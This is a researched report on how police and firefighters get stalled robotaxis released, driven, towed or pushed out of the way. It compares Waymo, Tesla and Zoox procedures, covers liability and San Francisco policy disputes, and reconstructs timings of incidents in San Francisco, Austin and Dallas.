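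4. Test the release. From the driver's seat, try to change gear or to turn the car on or off. If either works, the car is in manual mode.
5. Get the car ready. The instrument panel shows "READY" when the car is on, and "OFF" when its electrics are on but it will not drive. To release the parking brake, press the brake pedal and pull out the switch between the steering wheel and the driver's door.
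6. Shut the doors and drive the car out of the way.
7. Shift into Park, which also sets the parking brake, and press the start-stop button until "OFF" appears.
8. Tell Waymo where the car is and whether it may leave.

Waymo does not say how far a responder may drive the car or how it goes back to driving itself afterwards, so the last step is a precaution.

Asking for manual mode by name can save time. A crew that says only that the car is in the way may have to wait while Waymo's staff try other ways to help. The plate number is just as important when several Waymos are standing in a line, because one wrong digit could lead Waymo to release another car, leaving the firefighter with buttons that don't work.

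A responder in a hurry could easily shut the door out of habit after getting into the driver's seat, but until Waymo has released the car, the open door may be all that stops the software from driving off with the responder inside. According to a 2019 video about Waymo's minivans, reported by Li in *Waymo explains how first responders should handle self-driving cars*, at least one door should stay open until someone has disconnected the power or put the car in manual mode. It is safest to leave the door open while testing the gears too, and to close it only once they respond.

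If the controls don't respond, Waymo may not have finished releasing the car, and the responder should stay on the line. Releasing the car won't get it moving if the crew has cut the 12-volt cables or an airbag has gone off, so checking for both first can avoid a pointless request.

Manual mode also unlocks the rear trunk, which a responder can then open with the outside handle or a button to the left of the steering wheel. A crew that plans to cut the 12-volt supply should therefore ask for manual mode first if it has time.

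Crews handing back control of the car should say if they want it to stay put until the incident is over, because its cameras may not show that firefighters are about to run a hose across its path.

### With a passenger on board

Waymo's Jaguar guide does not specify whether a responder may drive the car with a passenger inside. When something interrupts a trip, Waymo checks on the riders, and its staff can order them another Waymo, which makes it easier to empty the car before moving it. A passenger who is awake and unhurt can get out on the sidewalk side and wait for the replacement while an officer moves the first car.

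A passenger is sometimes safer staying belted in for a short drive than getting out, for example in a live freeway lane or near a shooting. The officer should first explain what is about to happen, since the passenger may be alarmed when a stranger gets behind the wheel. The officer should also tell Waymo that the passenger is still on board. Whoever drives has to check that the doors stay closed, because Waymo lists an open door as preventing the car from driving itself but not as preventing a person from driving it.

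A passenger who does not wake up needs medical attention, which takes priority over clearing traffic. The crew should assess that person before moving the car, unless leaving it in place is more dangerous.

Asking a passenger to move the car will not work. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or gear selector, and the selector would not respond to them anyway.

### From the minivan to the Ojai

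Waymo's first protocol was a 41-page booklet that it gave California's Department of Motor Vehicles with its application to test cars without drivers. In the booklet, Waymo told the authorities to make calling a priority, according to Engadget's *Waymo tells law enforcement what to do in case of emergency* (2018). In the application, Waymo also outlined the training for its remote staff, who covered emergency procedures in the second week and practised escalating a case in the third.

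For the Chrysler minivans, Waymo (2021) told responders to call the hotline or press a "Live Help" button on the ceiling in front of the second-row seats, and to ask for manual mode. Responders then completed the release by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel as the representative directed.

On the Jaguar, the first step is to press the steering-wheel buttons, which starts the call. An officer who learned on the minivan and presses them expecting to take control will reach a Waymo employee instead. Someone already in the driver's seat no longer has to reach back for the ceiling button to make the call. The Jaguar's instructions also mention an identity check, which the minivan's did not. On both vehicles, Waymo's staff decide whether to release the car.

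The procedure also seems to apply to the Ojai van. Waymo told California's regulator in January 2026 that its passenger safety procedures generally apply in the same way to the Jaguar and the Ojai, and it described release by the event response team without distinguishing between the two. So an officer can expect to make the same request to the same team, but should check the Ojai's guide for where the buttons are and how the gear selector works.

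### Other cars with ordinary controls

Cruise's robotaxis were Chevrolet Bolts with a steering wheel and pedals, but under San Francisco Police Department guidelines, officers were not to open one unless there was an emergency. According to the guidelines, people monitored the driverless cars and spoke through them, and would lower a window to talk.

Fire crews also depended on Cruise's staff. The car that stopped on a hose on Hayes Street and the one that drove up to Station 5 both had the controls a firefighter would have needed to drive them, but both crews waited for Cruise.

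Tesla explains how responders take over its Model Y in more detail than Waymo does for the Jaguar. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a responder who has passed the badge check can get "vehicle control access". Tesla offers this only for cars with little damage, and only for a short drive to somewhere safer.

The Model Y takes some getting used to:

- Pressing the brake pedal wakes the car and lets the driver change gear.
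- The driver selects Drive, Reverse or Neutral on a strip on the left side of the touchscreen. There is also a selector on the overhead console, which works only while the driver holds down the brake.
- The car does not creep forward when the driver lifts off the brake. It moves only when the driver presses the accelerator.
- To park, the driver touches "P" on the strip or the console.

Tesla recommends that anyone who has never driven one of its cars learn the controls first. The advice makes sense for training, but an officer who first gets into a Model Y at a fire has little time to follow it.

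A Model Y that has pulled over for police exits self-driving mode automatically, but the officer still needs Tesla's permission to drive it. A Model Y that has stopped near a fire may still be in self-driving mode, which stays on while the car is parked or idle.

If nobody can drive the car but it still has low-voltage power, Tesla's staff can put it in Neutral or Tow Mode so a crew can push it a short distance. A responder who already has control access can turn on Tow Mode from the touchscreen. Tow Mode turns off and the parking brake engages if the car rolls faster than 5 mph, so the crew has to push slowly.

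Tesla also explains more clearly than Waymo what responders should do after moving the car. They immobilise it again. When they have finished, they remove whatever is holding it in place and tell Tesla's staff, who must review the incident before turning self-driving back on. This gives the crew some assurance that the car will not drive off as soon as someone shuts the door.

Texas publishes plans for many other vehicles, including MOIA America's *First Responder Interaction Plan* for the ID. Buzz, a Volkswagen van with ordinary controls. Responders can drive the van once it is out of self-driving mode, but MOIA wants them to contact its fleet support specialist in every situation. Motional has less need for a remote release in Nevada because its staff travel in or just behind the robotaxi and can presumably move it.

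Some companies have different instructions for different vehicles. The Texas Department of Public Safety lists one plan for Zoox's robotaxi and another for its test fleet, and Torc has one plan for 2023 and another for 2024 and newer. A dispatcher looking up the procedure for a crew may therefore need to ask what the vehicle looks like as well as which company runs it.

### Cars without a steering wheel

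A responder cannot drive a Zoox robotaxi, even with self-driving mode off, because it has no steering controls. The quickest way to clear the road is for Zoox to get the car moving under its own power. Its front and back are alike, so it can leave in the direction it came from without turning around.

Zoox says its car must go on a tow truck if it can't move under its own power. A crew can't count on rolling it aside by hand, because it weighs 5,842 pounds and even Zoox's staff at the scene can't release its electronic parking brake. If no Zoox staff are there, responders may push the car with a vehicle's push bumper, though this could damage its sensors.

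Tesla's Cybercab normally has no steering wheel or pedals either, but a responder may be able to drive it from the touchscreen. Tesla told crews in its June 2026 guide that they could push or move the car a very short distance with help from company staff, after showing a badge to the camera. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* quotes another passage from Tesla's instructions, about moving a working Cybercab with "onboard vehicle controls". SchwarzTech's *Don’t Get in a Crash in a Cybercab* quotes a Tesla plan in which a representative checks the responder's identity and then grants access to those controls.

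Two riders may have seen the Tesla Cybercab's manual controls in September 2026, days after the cars went into service in Austin. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026), they filmed a grey box on the touchscreen that contained a virtual joystick and buttons for stopping and honking. Swiping up and down was apparently meant to drive the car forward and back, and swiping sideways to steer it, but neither rider could get the car to move.

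Both riders associated the display with Tesla's charging stations, where an employee might need to move a car slowly into position, so responders may get a different screen. If they get the joystick, a firefighter will have to take off thick gloves to use it. The joystick won't work if the car has lost low-voltage power, because the touchscreen stops responding.

Pushing a Cybercab also requires low-voltage power and Tesla's help. The car has to be in Neutral. Otherwise, pushing it can overheat the motor and may give someone an electric shock if parts are exposed, even after a crew has cut the cable loop to isolate the high-voltage battery. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph. If an airbag has gone off and the car will not shift into Neutral, the crew must leave it where it is until someone can secure its wheels for transport.

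Gizmodo also highlighted an instruction to turn the front tyres by hand, which it took to be the way to steer a Cybercab while pushing it. Tesla's June guide gives that instruction for lining the car up with a tow truck's winch. A responder who turned a tyre by hand while colleagues pushed the car would have both hands on the tyre as it began to roll.

Tesla fits some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing. A responder who finds one of these cars should still contact Tesla before touching the controls, unless the car has to move immediately or nobody answers.

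The sign that self-driving is off also varies from one vehicle to the next:

| Vehicle | Sign that self-driving is off | What a responder can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | The gears change, or the car turns on or off | Drive it |
| Tesla Model Y | The blue "SELF-DRIVING" text is missing from the top left of the front screen. After a traffic stop or crash, the hazard lights also flash at about twice the normal speed | Drive it if Tesla grants access |
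| Tesla Cybercab | A Tesla representative confirms it | Move it a short way with Tesla's help |
| Zoox robotaxi | The service bay lights are off, orange or purple instead of green | Approach it, and have it towed if Zoox cannot move it |

The Jaguar is the only car that crews check for manual mode by trying the controls. Tesla warns that a Model Y may still be in self-driving mode even if it is stationary and shows no sign of it, so a crew should also wait for the representative's all-clear.

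### Who should be able to release a car

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all have their own staff decide whether to unlock a car's manual controls. They could instead give police and fire departments a code or a key to unlock the controls at the scene. California now requires companies to give emergency officials access to an "override system", equipment that lets someone at the scene move the car. But a crew that gets access through a phone call still has to wait for an answer.

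A key would ordinarily save a crew the few minutes it can take to get connected to an employee. It would help far more when calls fail, because a remote release needs a working phone or data connection and a free employee. A power cut can strand many cars and tie up the hotline at the same time, as San Francisco's blackout did in December 2025.

The guides offer little help in that situation. If a crew cannot contact Waymo in an emergency, the company tells it to use "appropriate means" to get the Jaguar off the road, and warns that this will probably damage the sensors. Tesla tells crews to lift and tow the Model Y when neither its staff nor a responder can drive it. A firefighter with a key could drive an undamaged car away without breaking anything.

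A shared access code could make robotaxis easier to steal, since they stand empty on public streets and one leaked code could unlock a whole fleet. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies, and a code known to all of them would not stay secret for long. A physical master key would have the same weakness, since someone could lose, lend or copy it.

Police could also misuse a key that let them release the car without calling the company. Waymo requires a search warrant, subpoena or similar legal process before it gives officers data from a car, but an officer with a key might be tempted to take the whole vehicle with its recordings. A call at least gives the company a record of who asked for the car and why.

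The companies also have a safety reason to stay involved. A representative may know things that an officer working alone could miss, such as that a passenger is lying on the back seat or that a crash has disabled the drive, and can talk the officer through unfamiliar controls. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, sponsored by the Texas Department of Transportation and the Federal Highway Administration, addressed part of this problem. It led to one guide for recognising the vehicles and another for dealing with them.

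A company could reduce the risk of theft by giving each department its own code, canceling any code that leaks, and limiting a released car to walking pace. But if the car has to check the code with the company's computers, the code may fail in the same outage that cut off the hotline. Letting the car check the code on its own would avoid that problem, but the company may then be unable to cancel a stolen code until the car is back online.

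Waymo's public position is that takeovers should be rare. In a statement that Futurism quoted in March 2026, the company said first responders had asked for the ability to disengage the driving system and move a stalled car. Waymo recognised that they needed this ability but did not "seek to make it the default". It prefers the car to drive itself out of the lane when it can.

San Francisco officials also want their crews to drive fewer robotaxis, but they blame Waymo for how often it happens. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing that month that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, which she called untenable. Police had helped move Waymos at at least four intersections during the blackout, sometimes by driving them.

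Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing to free responders for emergencies. Sam Cooper, an incident response specialist at the company, cited the training it had given them. Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the work and was only offering to train them better. Another supervisor, Alan Wong, agreed that responders should not have to provide roadside assistance.

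Carroll and the supervisors were asking Waymo to take on more of the work, which means sending its own people sooner or building cars that get stuck less often. A key would shorten each job, but it would not resolve that complaint, and it could make it easier for a company to leave the job to the fire department.

For a single stalled car, the call to the company is worth keeping as long as someone answers quickly, because it lets the company check who is asking and whether anyone is inside. The case for giving crews a key is much stronger during a large outage. One compromise would be a code that limits the car to a very low speed and works only when the car has lost contact with the company or the hotline has gone unanswered for a set time. A thief would gain little from the code, and a crew in a blackout could try it before resorting to force.

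### Who is liable while an officer drives

An officer who takes the wheel could hit a parked car, a hose or a person. Waymo's Jaguar guide does not say who would pay. It says that moving a car by force in an emergency will probably damage the sensors, but not whether the company would bill the city for that damage.

In its towing instructions, Tesla disclaims responsibility for damage "caused by or during transport of the vehicle". Its driving instructions contain no similar disclaimer. A police department would be unwise to assume that the towing disclaimer covers an officer driving the car, or that Tesla would pay for a crash.

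General law fills some of the gap. California's Vehicle Code makes a public agency liable when an employee drives any motor vehicle negligently on the job, even if the agency doesn't own it. If an officer carelessly scraped a van while moving a Waymo, the city would probably have to pay. Liability is less clear, and the company might share it, if the car contributed to the crash, for example because its brakes failed or the company turned self-driving back on too soon.

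In Texas, commercial operators must carry liability insurance and fit a device that records information for use after a collision, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). The recording could help establish whether the officer or the software was driving. Whether the insurance covers an officer who drives the car would depend on the policy.

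Departments can settle some of this before an accident by asking each company in writing who pays for damage during a takeover. At the scene, an officer can note the representative's name, any damage already on the car, and the times it was released and handed back. If someone later disputes who was in control, those notes will help show when the officer's responsibility began and ended.

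## Removing the car by company crew, tow truck or force

Police and firefighters sometimes can't drive the car away. A Jaguar can't be driven once an airbag has gone off or its main battery is empty, a Zoox has no steering wheel, and Waymo may refuse to release a car or fail to answer. Responders can then wait for the company's workers, call a tow truck, or force the car aside.

### Waymo's roadside workers

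Waymo says on its support page for riders that if a car stops and cannot continue, roadside assistance will arrive "within a few minutes". A worker in a yellow safety vest parks nearby, unlocks the car from outside, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the destination. If the area needs securing first, workers may help police put traffic cones around the car.

That promise to passengers is loose, because the page doesn't give a response time in minutes or state how many people are on the team, where they wait or how many cars each of them covers. Waymo's Jaguar guide offers responders even less, stating only that the company will send the team "when needed".

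Once Waymo has sent a worker, the car's passenger screen shows that worker's vehicle on a map, which gives a crew deciding whether to wait a better estimate of the arrival time. If the car is locked and empty, the event response team should be able to tell the crew how far away the worker is.

Waymo also pays outsiders to rescue its cars. In Los Angeles, it finds tow-truck operators through Honk, an Uber-like app for towing companies, according to *When robot taxis get stuck*, a Washington Post story by Bonos published just after the December 2025 blackout. Some of these jobs consist of closing a door, and one operator said she earned $22 to $24 for doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that a DoorDash courier in Atlanta was offered $6.25 to accept the same task and $5 more to finish it.

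Firefighters can close a car's door themselves in seconds if they recognise the problem. On the Sunset Strip, a Jaguar stood in the street with its lights flashing while a synthetic voice asked passers-by to close its right rear door. The door looked shut to Don Adkins, a passer-by, but he pushed it until it closed fully and the car drove off. Another car was stuck because a seat belt had caught in the door. A crew should check for a loose door or a trapped belt before calling for a tow, and stand clear when the door shuts. The Ojai's sliding doors can close automatically, so the problem should become less common as Waymo adds more of the vans.

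### What a tow truck needs

Waymo sets these rules for towing the Jaguar:

- Carry it on a flatbed truck or trailer. Towing it on all four wheels, or with the front or rear pair lifted, can cause serious damage.
- Switch on the electrical system and leave the smart key inside the car.
- Make sure the steering column is unlocked.
- Activate the transmission's park release before starting the recovery.

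The rules assume that the car's electrics work, but they may not in a car that needs a tow. Two Los Angeles tow operators told Bonos they collect Waymos that have run out of charge. Waymo said its cars rarely run out outside a depot.

When the high-voltage battery is empty, the 12-volt battery may keep the gear selector and parking brake working for a while, but nothing recharges it and flashing hazard lights will drain it. Once it is dead, the wheels stay locked if the car is in Park. A tow operator may be able to restore power with a portable booster, but Waymo's towing instructions do not cover this. Otherwise the operator has to drag the car onto the truck with its wheels locked or put wheeled dollies under it.

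Firefighters who cut the 12-volt supply cause the same problem immediately, and a booster is less likely to fix it because they have removed a piece of each cable. They should tell the towing company about the cut before the truck sets out, so that the operator brings dollies. Anyone lifting the Jaguar has to keep the jack away from the high-voltage battery under the floor. The lifting points are behind the trim on the sills, below the doors.

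Even if the car has full power, the tow operator may need Waymo to authorise manual mode. A responder can request this while the truck is on its way. These rules apply to the Jaguar, not the Ojai. The Governors Highway Safety Association and Waymo designed an online safety course for tow-truck operators, among others, but the driver police happen to call may not have taken it.

### Why the truck may not come quickly

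Finding the car can take longer than loading it. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns JJK Towing, told Bonos that her workers do not always get a precise location and can spend 10 minutes to an hour looking. Some Los Angeles streets are too narrow for the full rig needed to tow an all-wheel-drive Jaguar, so the workers search on foot. Waymo replied that it has a backup GPS source to track its cars. An officer at the car can make the search unnecessary by giving the towing company the nearest address and the direction from which a large truck can get in.

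Low pay is another obstacle. Cuevas said she gets $60 to $80 for a tow through Honk, which does not always cover her fuel and labour. During the San Francisco blackout, Jesus Ajuiñiga of Alpha Towing and Recovery turned down Waymo's requests because the offer was below the $250 he normally charges to send a flatbed for an all-wheel-drive car. He also worried about having to pay for repairs if he damaged the sensors.

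Two or three operators are too few to represent the whole trade, but their accounts suggest that hiring tow trucks job by job is unreliable when many cars stall at once. Operators then have plenty of other work and can refuse low-paying jobs. A standing contract with a fixed rate and a clear rule on sensor damage would make a truck more likely to come.

On 4 July 2026, several Waymos ran out of power in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A fire crew blocked by one of those cars could not have waited that long for a tow truck.

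### Moving the car by force

Waymo allows responders to move the Jaguar by "appropriate means" in an emergency, and this permission overrides its towing rules. The guide lists being unable to contact the company as an example of such an emergency but does not require it. Responders could therefore reasonably use force when someone at Waymo answers but cannot get the car moving in time.

The guide does not specify which methods are appropriate or where to push. The Jaguar has sensor housings at the front, at the rear and on the front fenders, so a bumper pushing on either end will probably hit one. If the car is in Park, its wheels are locked, so the tyres have to skid whether the car is pushed or pulled with a winch or tow strap.

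Before using force, the crew should make sure that nobody is inside the car or standing between the vehicles. They should also choose a place where the car can stay, because a car with broken sensors may not be able to drive itself away. Chocking the wheels afterwards keeps the car in place.

Fire engines do not seem to have pushed a robotaxi out of the way in any well-known case, and it is unclear whether fire departments have written rules for doing so. San Francisco's crews prefer to drive around the car, and do so "if there is enough room", according to Mariano Elias of the city's fire department in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). He described engines ending up nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. He said scanning the QR code works only some of the time.

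Departments would benefit from deciding in advance whether crews may push a stalled robotaxi. A fire engine driver who doesn't know whether pushing is allowed will probably hesitate, and may worry about damaging the engine or the robotaxi. A short rule could cover who may order a push, which vehicle should do it and what to check first. Zoox's instructions on push bumpers are a starting point.

### Whose job it is

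San Francisco officials object more to the routine work of moving cars than to the rare use of force. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives accepted at the hearing that the company relied too much on responders to remove its disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency. This fits Waymo's public position that takeovers should be rare.

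In its January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said it knew of two cars that responders had moved themselves during the blackout. SFCTA reported that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved. On those figures, Waymo's workers and contractors did about 97% of the retrievals.

But the count understates the burden on the city. Some of the cars that Waymo collected were parked out of the way of traffic, so responders probably handled a larger share of the urgent removals than the count suggests. The count also leaves out police who stood at an intersection and phoned Waymo or a tow truck, and firefighters who dealt with a car without driving it. Pat Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the hearing that a firefighter had left other work at a scene to deal with a Waymo encroaching on it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December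 power outage*).

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, which would have shown how quickly its roadside crews arrived. It also would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, or give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Its refusal to give the ratio is hard to understand, since two weeks earlier it had told Senator Markey how many remote staff and cars it had across its whole fleet.

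Responders have a practical reason to keep doing some of this work because they are already at the scene. Axios reported that, by Waymo's account, the episode in Austin lasted under three minutes, from the blocked ambulance to the parking garage. Even a roadside worker waiting a few streets away might not have moved the car that quickly. When a grass fire closed Interstate 280 on 30 August, a California Highway Patrol officer took over a Waymo and steered it off the freeway, according to The Almanac. A company worker would have had to reach the car along a closed road.

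The stronger claim against the companies is about non-urgent work. Someone has to stay with a car until the tow truck comes, move one still blocking a lane hours after a fire, and park one after a passenger who fell asleep in it has gone home. These jobs don't require police powers or firefighting equipment, and a company worker who arrives in 15 minutes can do them as well as an officer can.

### Crews nearby

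California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 1246, which requires robotaxi companies to supply "local incident technicians" whom emergency responders can contact at the scene and who can help with crashes and obstructions. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

How much this relieves police and firefighters will depend on how many technicians there are and where they wait. A technician across San Francisco Bay would count as local but be of little use during a traffic jam. Companies could station technicians near a planned event such as a fireworks show, but they couldn't do that for a house fire.

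The law also provides for local penalties when a robotaxi blocks responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. Thirty minutes is a long time for a fire crew to wait, and the threshold could weaken the company's incentive to send a technician. If an officer drives the car away after ten minutes, the company would apparently owe nothing, even though the city did the work. The penalties are therefore likely to apply only when nobody can move the car.

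In July 2026, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to show that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes, EVwire reported. Such a test would reveal a shortage of tow trucks or roadside workers before an emergency. Lurie had to ask the state because he has little authority over robotaxis, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

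### Charging for the time

Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that she was working on a "cost recovery fee" to charge companies when their driverless cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. Later that month, she was still working on the fee structure, according to The Voice of San Francisco (2026).

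A fee could apply even to a ten-minute job, unlike a penalty that starts after 30 minutes, and it would give companies a reason to send their own workers whenever that costs them less. Deciding what counts as a false report would be harder. In a city like Austin, calls about sleeping passengers probably take up far more of responders' time than stalled cars do, so a fee that excluded those calls would recover little. But a company charged for every such call might wait longer before calling 911, and a few of those passengers are ill. Charging only when the remote assistant could have seen that the passenger was breathing would reduce that risk, though it would lead to disputes over what the camera showed.

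The city would also need to know how much time it has lost, but Local News Matters noted there is no easy way to work out the cost of the roadside help responders have given Waymo. Elias said San Francisco's fire department had 31 internal reports from its officers about driverless cars, and the city's Traffic Management Center has tracked complaints about "unplanned stops", according to Futurism (2026). Neither set of records was designed for billing, and an officer who spends five minutes moving a car may never write it down.

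Waymo's data would help fill the gaps, but the company claims confidentiality for the stoppage figures it reports to the state every quarter. It told the regulator that publishing the figures from the blackout did not waive that claim. Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to report how quickly they respond to incidents, but not until 2028. Until then, a dispatcher could log when a crew reports a blocking robotaxi and when the road is clear, which would be enough to measure the delay.

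## How long it took at single emergency scenes

Without such a log, estimates of how long it takes to clear a robotaxi rely on firefighters' reports, bystanders' videos, police body camera footage and occasional company remarks. A complete timeline would show when the car got in the way, when someone reached the company, when the company released control, and when the road was clear. None of the cases below has a public record of all four times.

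### An engine shut in its station

At 8:08 a.m. on 5 June 2023, dispatchers sent Engine 2, based in San Francisco's North Beach, to someone who was short of breath. A Waymo with a passenger in the back was blocking the engine's bay. The passenger got out and walked away. A firefighter got in and told Waymo's representative that the car had to move at once. The representative was "flustered" and tried to override the car remotely, according to the crew's report to the San Francisco Fire Department. More than two minutes passed before the car moved and the engine could leave.

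Two days later, at 7:47 a.m. on 7 June according to the report, a Waymo was again in front of the same bay, and the crew radioed that it could not leave for a medical call. Firefighters knocked on the car's windows to reach someone at Waymo, and it took over eight minutes to have the car put into manual mode. The report doesn't record how much of that time passed before anyone answered, or when the bay was clear. It also doesn't include Waymo's account, though the officer notified the company's liaison for first responders.

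Engine 2 lost the full eight minutes because the stalled car kept it from leaving its station. A crew already on the road can often go around a stalled car.

Other reports from that spring and summer show that eight minutes was not exceptional in San Francisco:

- On Noe Street on 30 May, a Waymo took about six minutes to get out of the way. Its representative had told a battalion chief that only a person at the car could move it, and that roadside assistance was about three minutes away. The car then turned around by itself.
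- On Collingwood Street on 22 June, a Waymo blocked a one-way street for ten minutes.
- On Sacramento Street on 20 April, after firefighters had chocked a Cruise car's wheel and called the company, an operator needed eight to ten minutes to back it out of the fire scene.
- On 17th Street on 19 June, a Cruise car boxed in an engine for more than ten minutes outside the company's own parking lot. Technicians there said someone from the main campus had to move it. Nobody had come by the time the engine squeezed past.

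Detours also delay crews. On 15 June, a rescue squad came upon a stopped Waymo on narrow Julian Avenue, backed out and took another street. The crew estimated the delay at about four minutes, even though it had not waited for Waymo to do anything.

### Police at the wheel in Chinatown

By January 2025, San Francisco police were getting into stalled Waymos and driving them away. On the evening of 8 January, at least two Waymos stalled among the thousands of people in Chinatown for Mayor Daniel Lurie's inauguration party, Mission Local (2025) reported. One car held up a city bus, but Mission Local did not mention any blocked ambulance or fire engine.

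That car got stuck at about 6:40 p.m. at Sacramento Street and Grant Avenue, where two limousines had double-parked. Police officers and community ambassadors arrived within a couple of minutes. Someone who appeared to be an officer drove the car away, but only after the limousines had pulled over. How long this took may have depended on the limousines, since manual mode doesn't help much while the obstruction is still there.

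The second car stalled just after 7 p.m. at Washington Street and Grant Avenue. An officer got into the driver's seat and studied the dashboard while colleagues asked whether he could drive it and whether he was sure. He then drove the car away. Nobody recorded when either road was clear, or how and when the officers reached Waymo.

SFist (2025) thought the police had taken less time that evening than the eight-minute wait in North Beach. That may well be true, but without clearance times the difference can't be measured. Waymo did not immediately respond to Mission Local. The police referred SFist's questions about taking over the cars to Waymo, which pointed to its emergency response guide.

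Police had also driven away a Waymo in 2024, after it failed to make a U-turn on California Street and stopped Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. Officers patrolling nearby stepped in quickly, according to Bender in *Waymo self-driving car interrupts Harris' motorcade in San Francisco*. That case and the Chinatown ones had an advantage over most stalls because police were already close by.

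### Half an hour on Interstate 280

During the August 2025 grass fire near Redwood City, Waymo called the emergency services about a robotaxi stuck on Interstate 280. The highway patrol was turning traffic around, and the robotaxi could not follow. Remote staff tried and failed to free it, according to Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, a digest of an investigation by the technology news site TechCrunch.

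One of the employees then phoned 911, said "our car is not able to turn around", and wanted officers at the scene to drive it away. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes the call from a recording TechCrunch obtained.

The only published time is about 30 minutes, and what it measures is uncertain. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that drew partly on TechCrunch, reported that a highway patrol officer spent that long moving the car to a park-and-ride lot. But the half hour may have started with the 911 call, and much of it could have been spent waiting for an available officer. It is unknown when the car got stuck or when Waymo released it. The officer probably did not need long to prove their identity, since Waymo had asked for their help.

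### Austin and Dallas, step by step

Two cases from 2026 have much better records, because someone filmed them. The video of the Waymo near the Austin shooting on 1 March lasts nearly two minutes. It begins with the car already across the road, so it doesn't show when the blockage started. Axios gives these steps:

1. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrives and scans the QR code on the car.
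2. About 30 seconds later, he has reached Waymo and is in the front seat.
3. Over nearly a minute more, he gets the car out of self-driving mode and drives it into a parking garage.

The Texas Tribune (2026) also found from the video that the officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes, which leaves up to about a minute before filming began. Texas Public Radio reported that Austin police told the city council that moving the car took "a few minutes". These figures could all be right if they were timed from different moments.

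Waymo said the car began its U-turn after reaching a blocked road and paused when another ambulance appeared, according to The Dallas Express. So a pause meant to give way may have helped keep the car in front of an ambulance.

Although the officer acted quickly, the ambulance in the video turned around, Natario (2026) reported in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quoted Captain Christa Stedman of Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services as saying that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access but had not significantly affected patient care. Other crews were already at work, since the first officers and paramedics had responded within 57 seconds, according to the police chief.

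The Dallas case took about twice as long. On 28 May, a gas explosion and fire killed three people at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighbourhood. The date comes from Audacy's *Dallas deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*. Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sideways in a nearby street. He had never dealt with a driverless car and said he had no idea what to do.

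A Dallas deputy constable's body camera recorded him telling the car to go forward, reaching in to grab the steering wheel, then pressing a button for rider support. According to *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, an article on the motoring site Guessing Headlights, he waited more than a minute for an answer and another 2 minutes and 8 seconds for control of the car.

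KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes that second wait. Banda said there was a fire around the corner and asked for the car to be moved. The assistant answered "One second", and more than 30 seconds passed before the assistant reported a problem with the system. When Banda said he would move the car himself, the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. Banda replied, "Come on, man, we need you to move it." He then drove the car out of the street. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes.

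Waymo disputes that its car was holding anyone up. In a statement quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, the company said the car was making a three-point turn to leave and was yielding to other traffic when the officer approached. It said the street "remained clear" and other vehicles were able to pass freely.

That may be true of cars, but a fire engine needs a wider gap. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the assistant's remark to Banda that the system seemed to be having "a minor issue". Waymo has not explained why its own employee could not get the car moving if it was only waiting its turn.

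The delay probably did little harm. Banda said another engine was coming down the street with hoses just as Waymo released the car to him, so he seems to have cleared the way in time. In FOX 4's *Dallas apartment explosion*, he said the gas company's struggle to find a shutoff valve kept firefighters out of the building.

### Cases with a rough time or none

Some Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police activity had blocked, and an officer could not have driven them away. Resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote assistance, John Maddox, a senior safety director at Zoox, said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. Axios gives no date or sequence of steps, and it is unclear whether the cars delayed the police.

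On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway. A guest, David Munoz, filmed what AutoSpies called a "slow-motion standoff". AutoSpies gives no times and doesn't say whether the crew contacted Waymo or how the standoff ended. The problem persisted in Austin six months after the shooting, but this account doesn't show whether responders had become any quicker at solving it.

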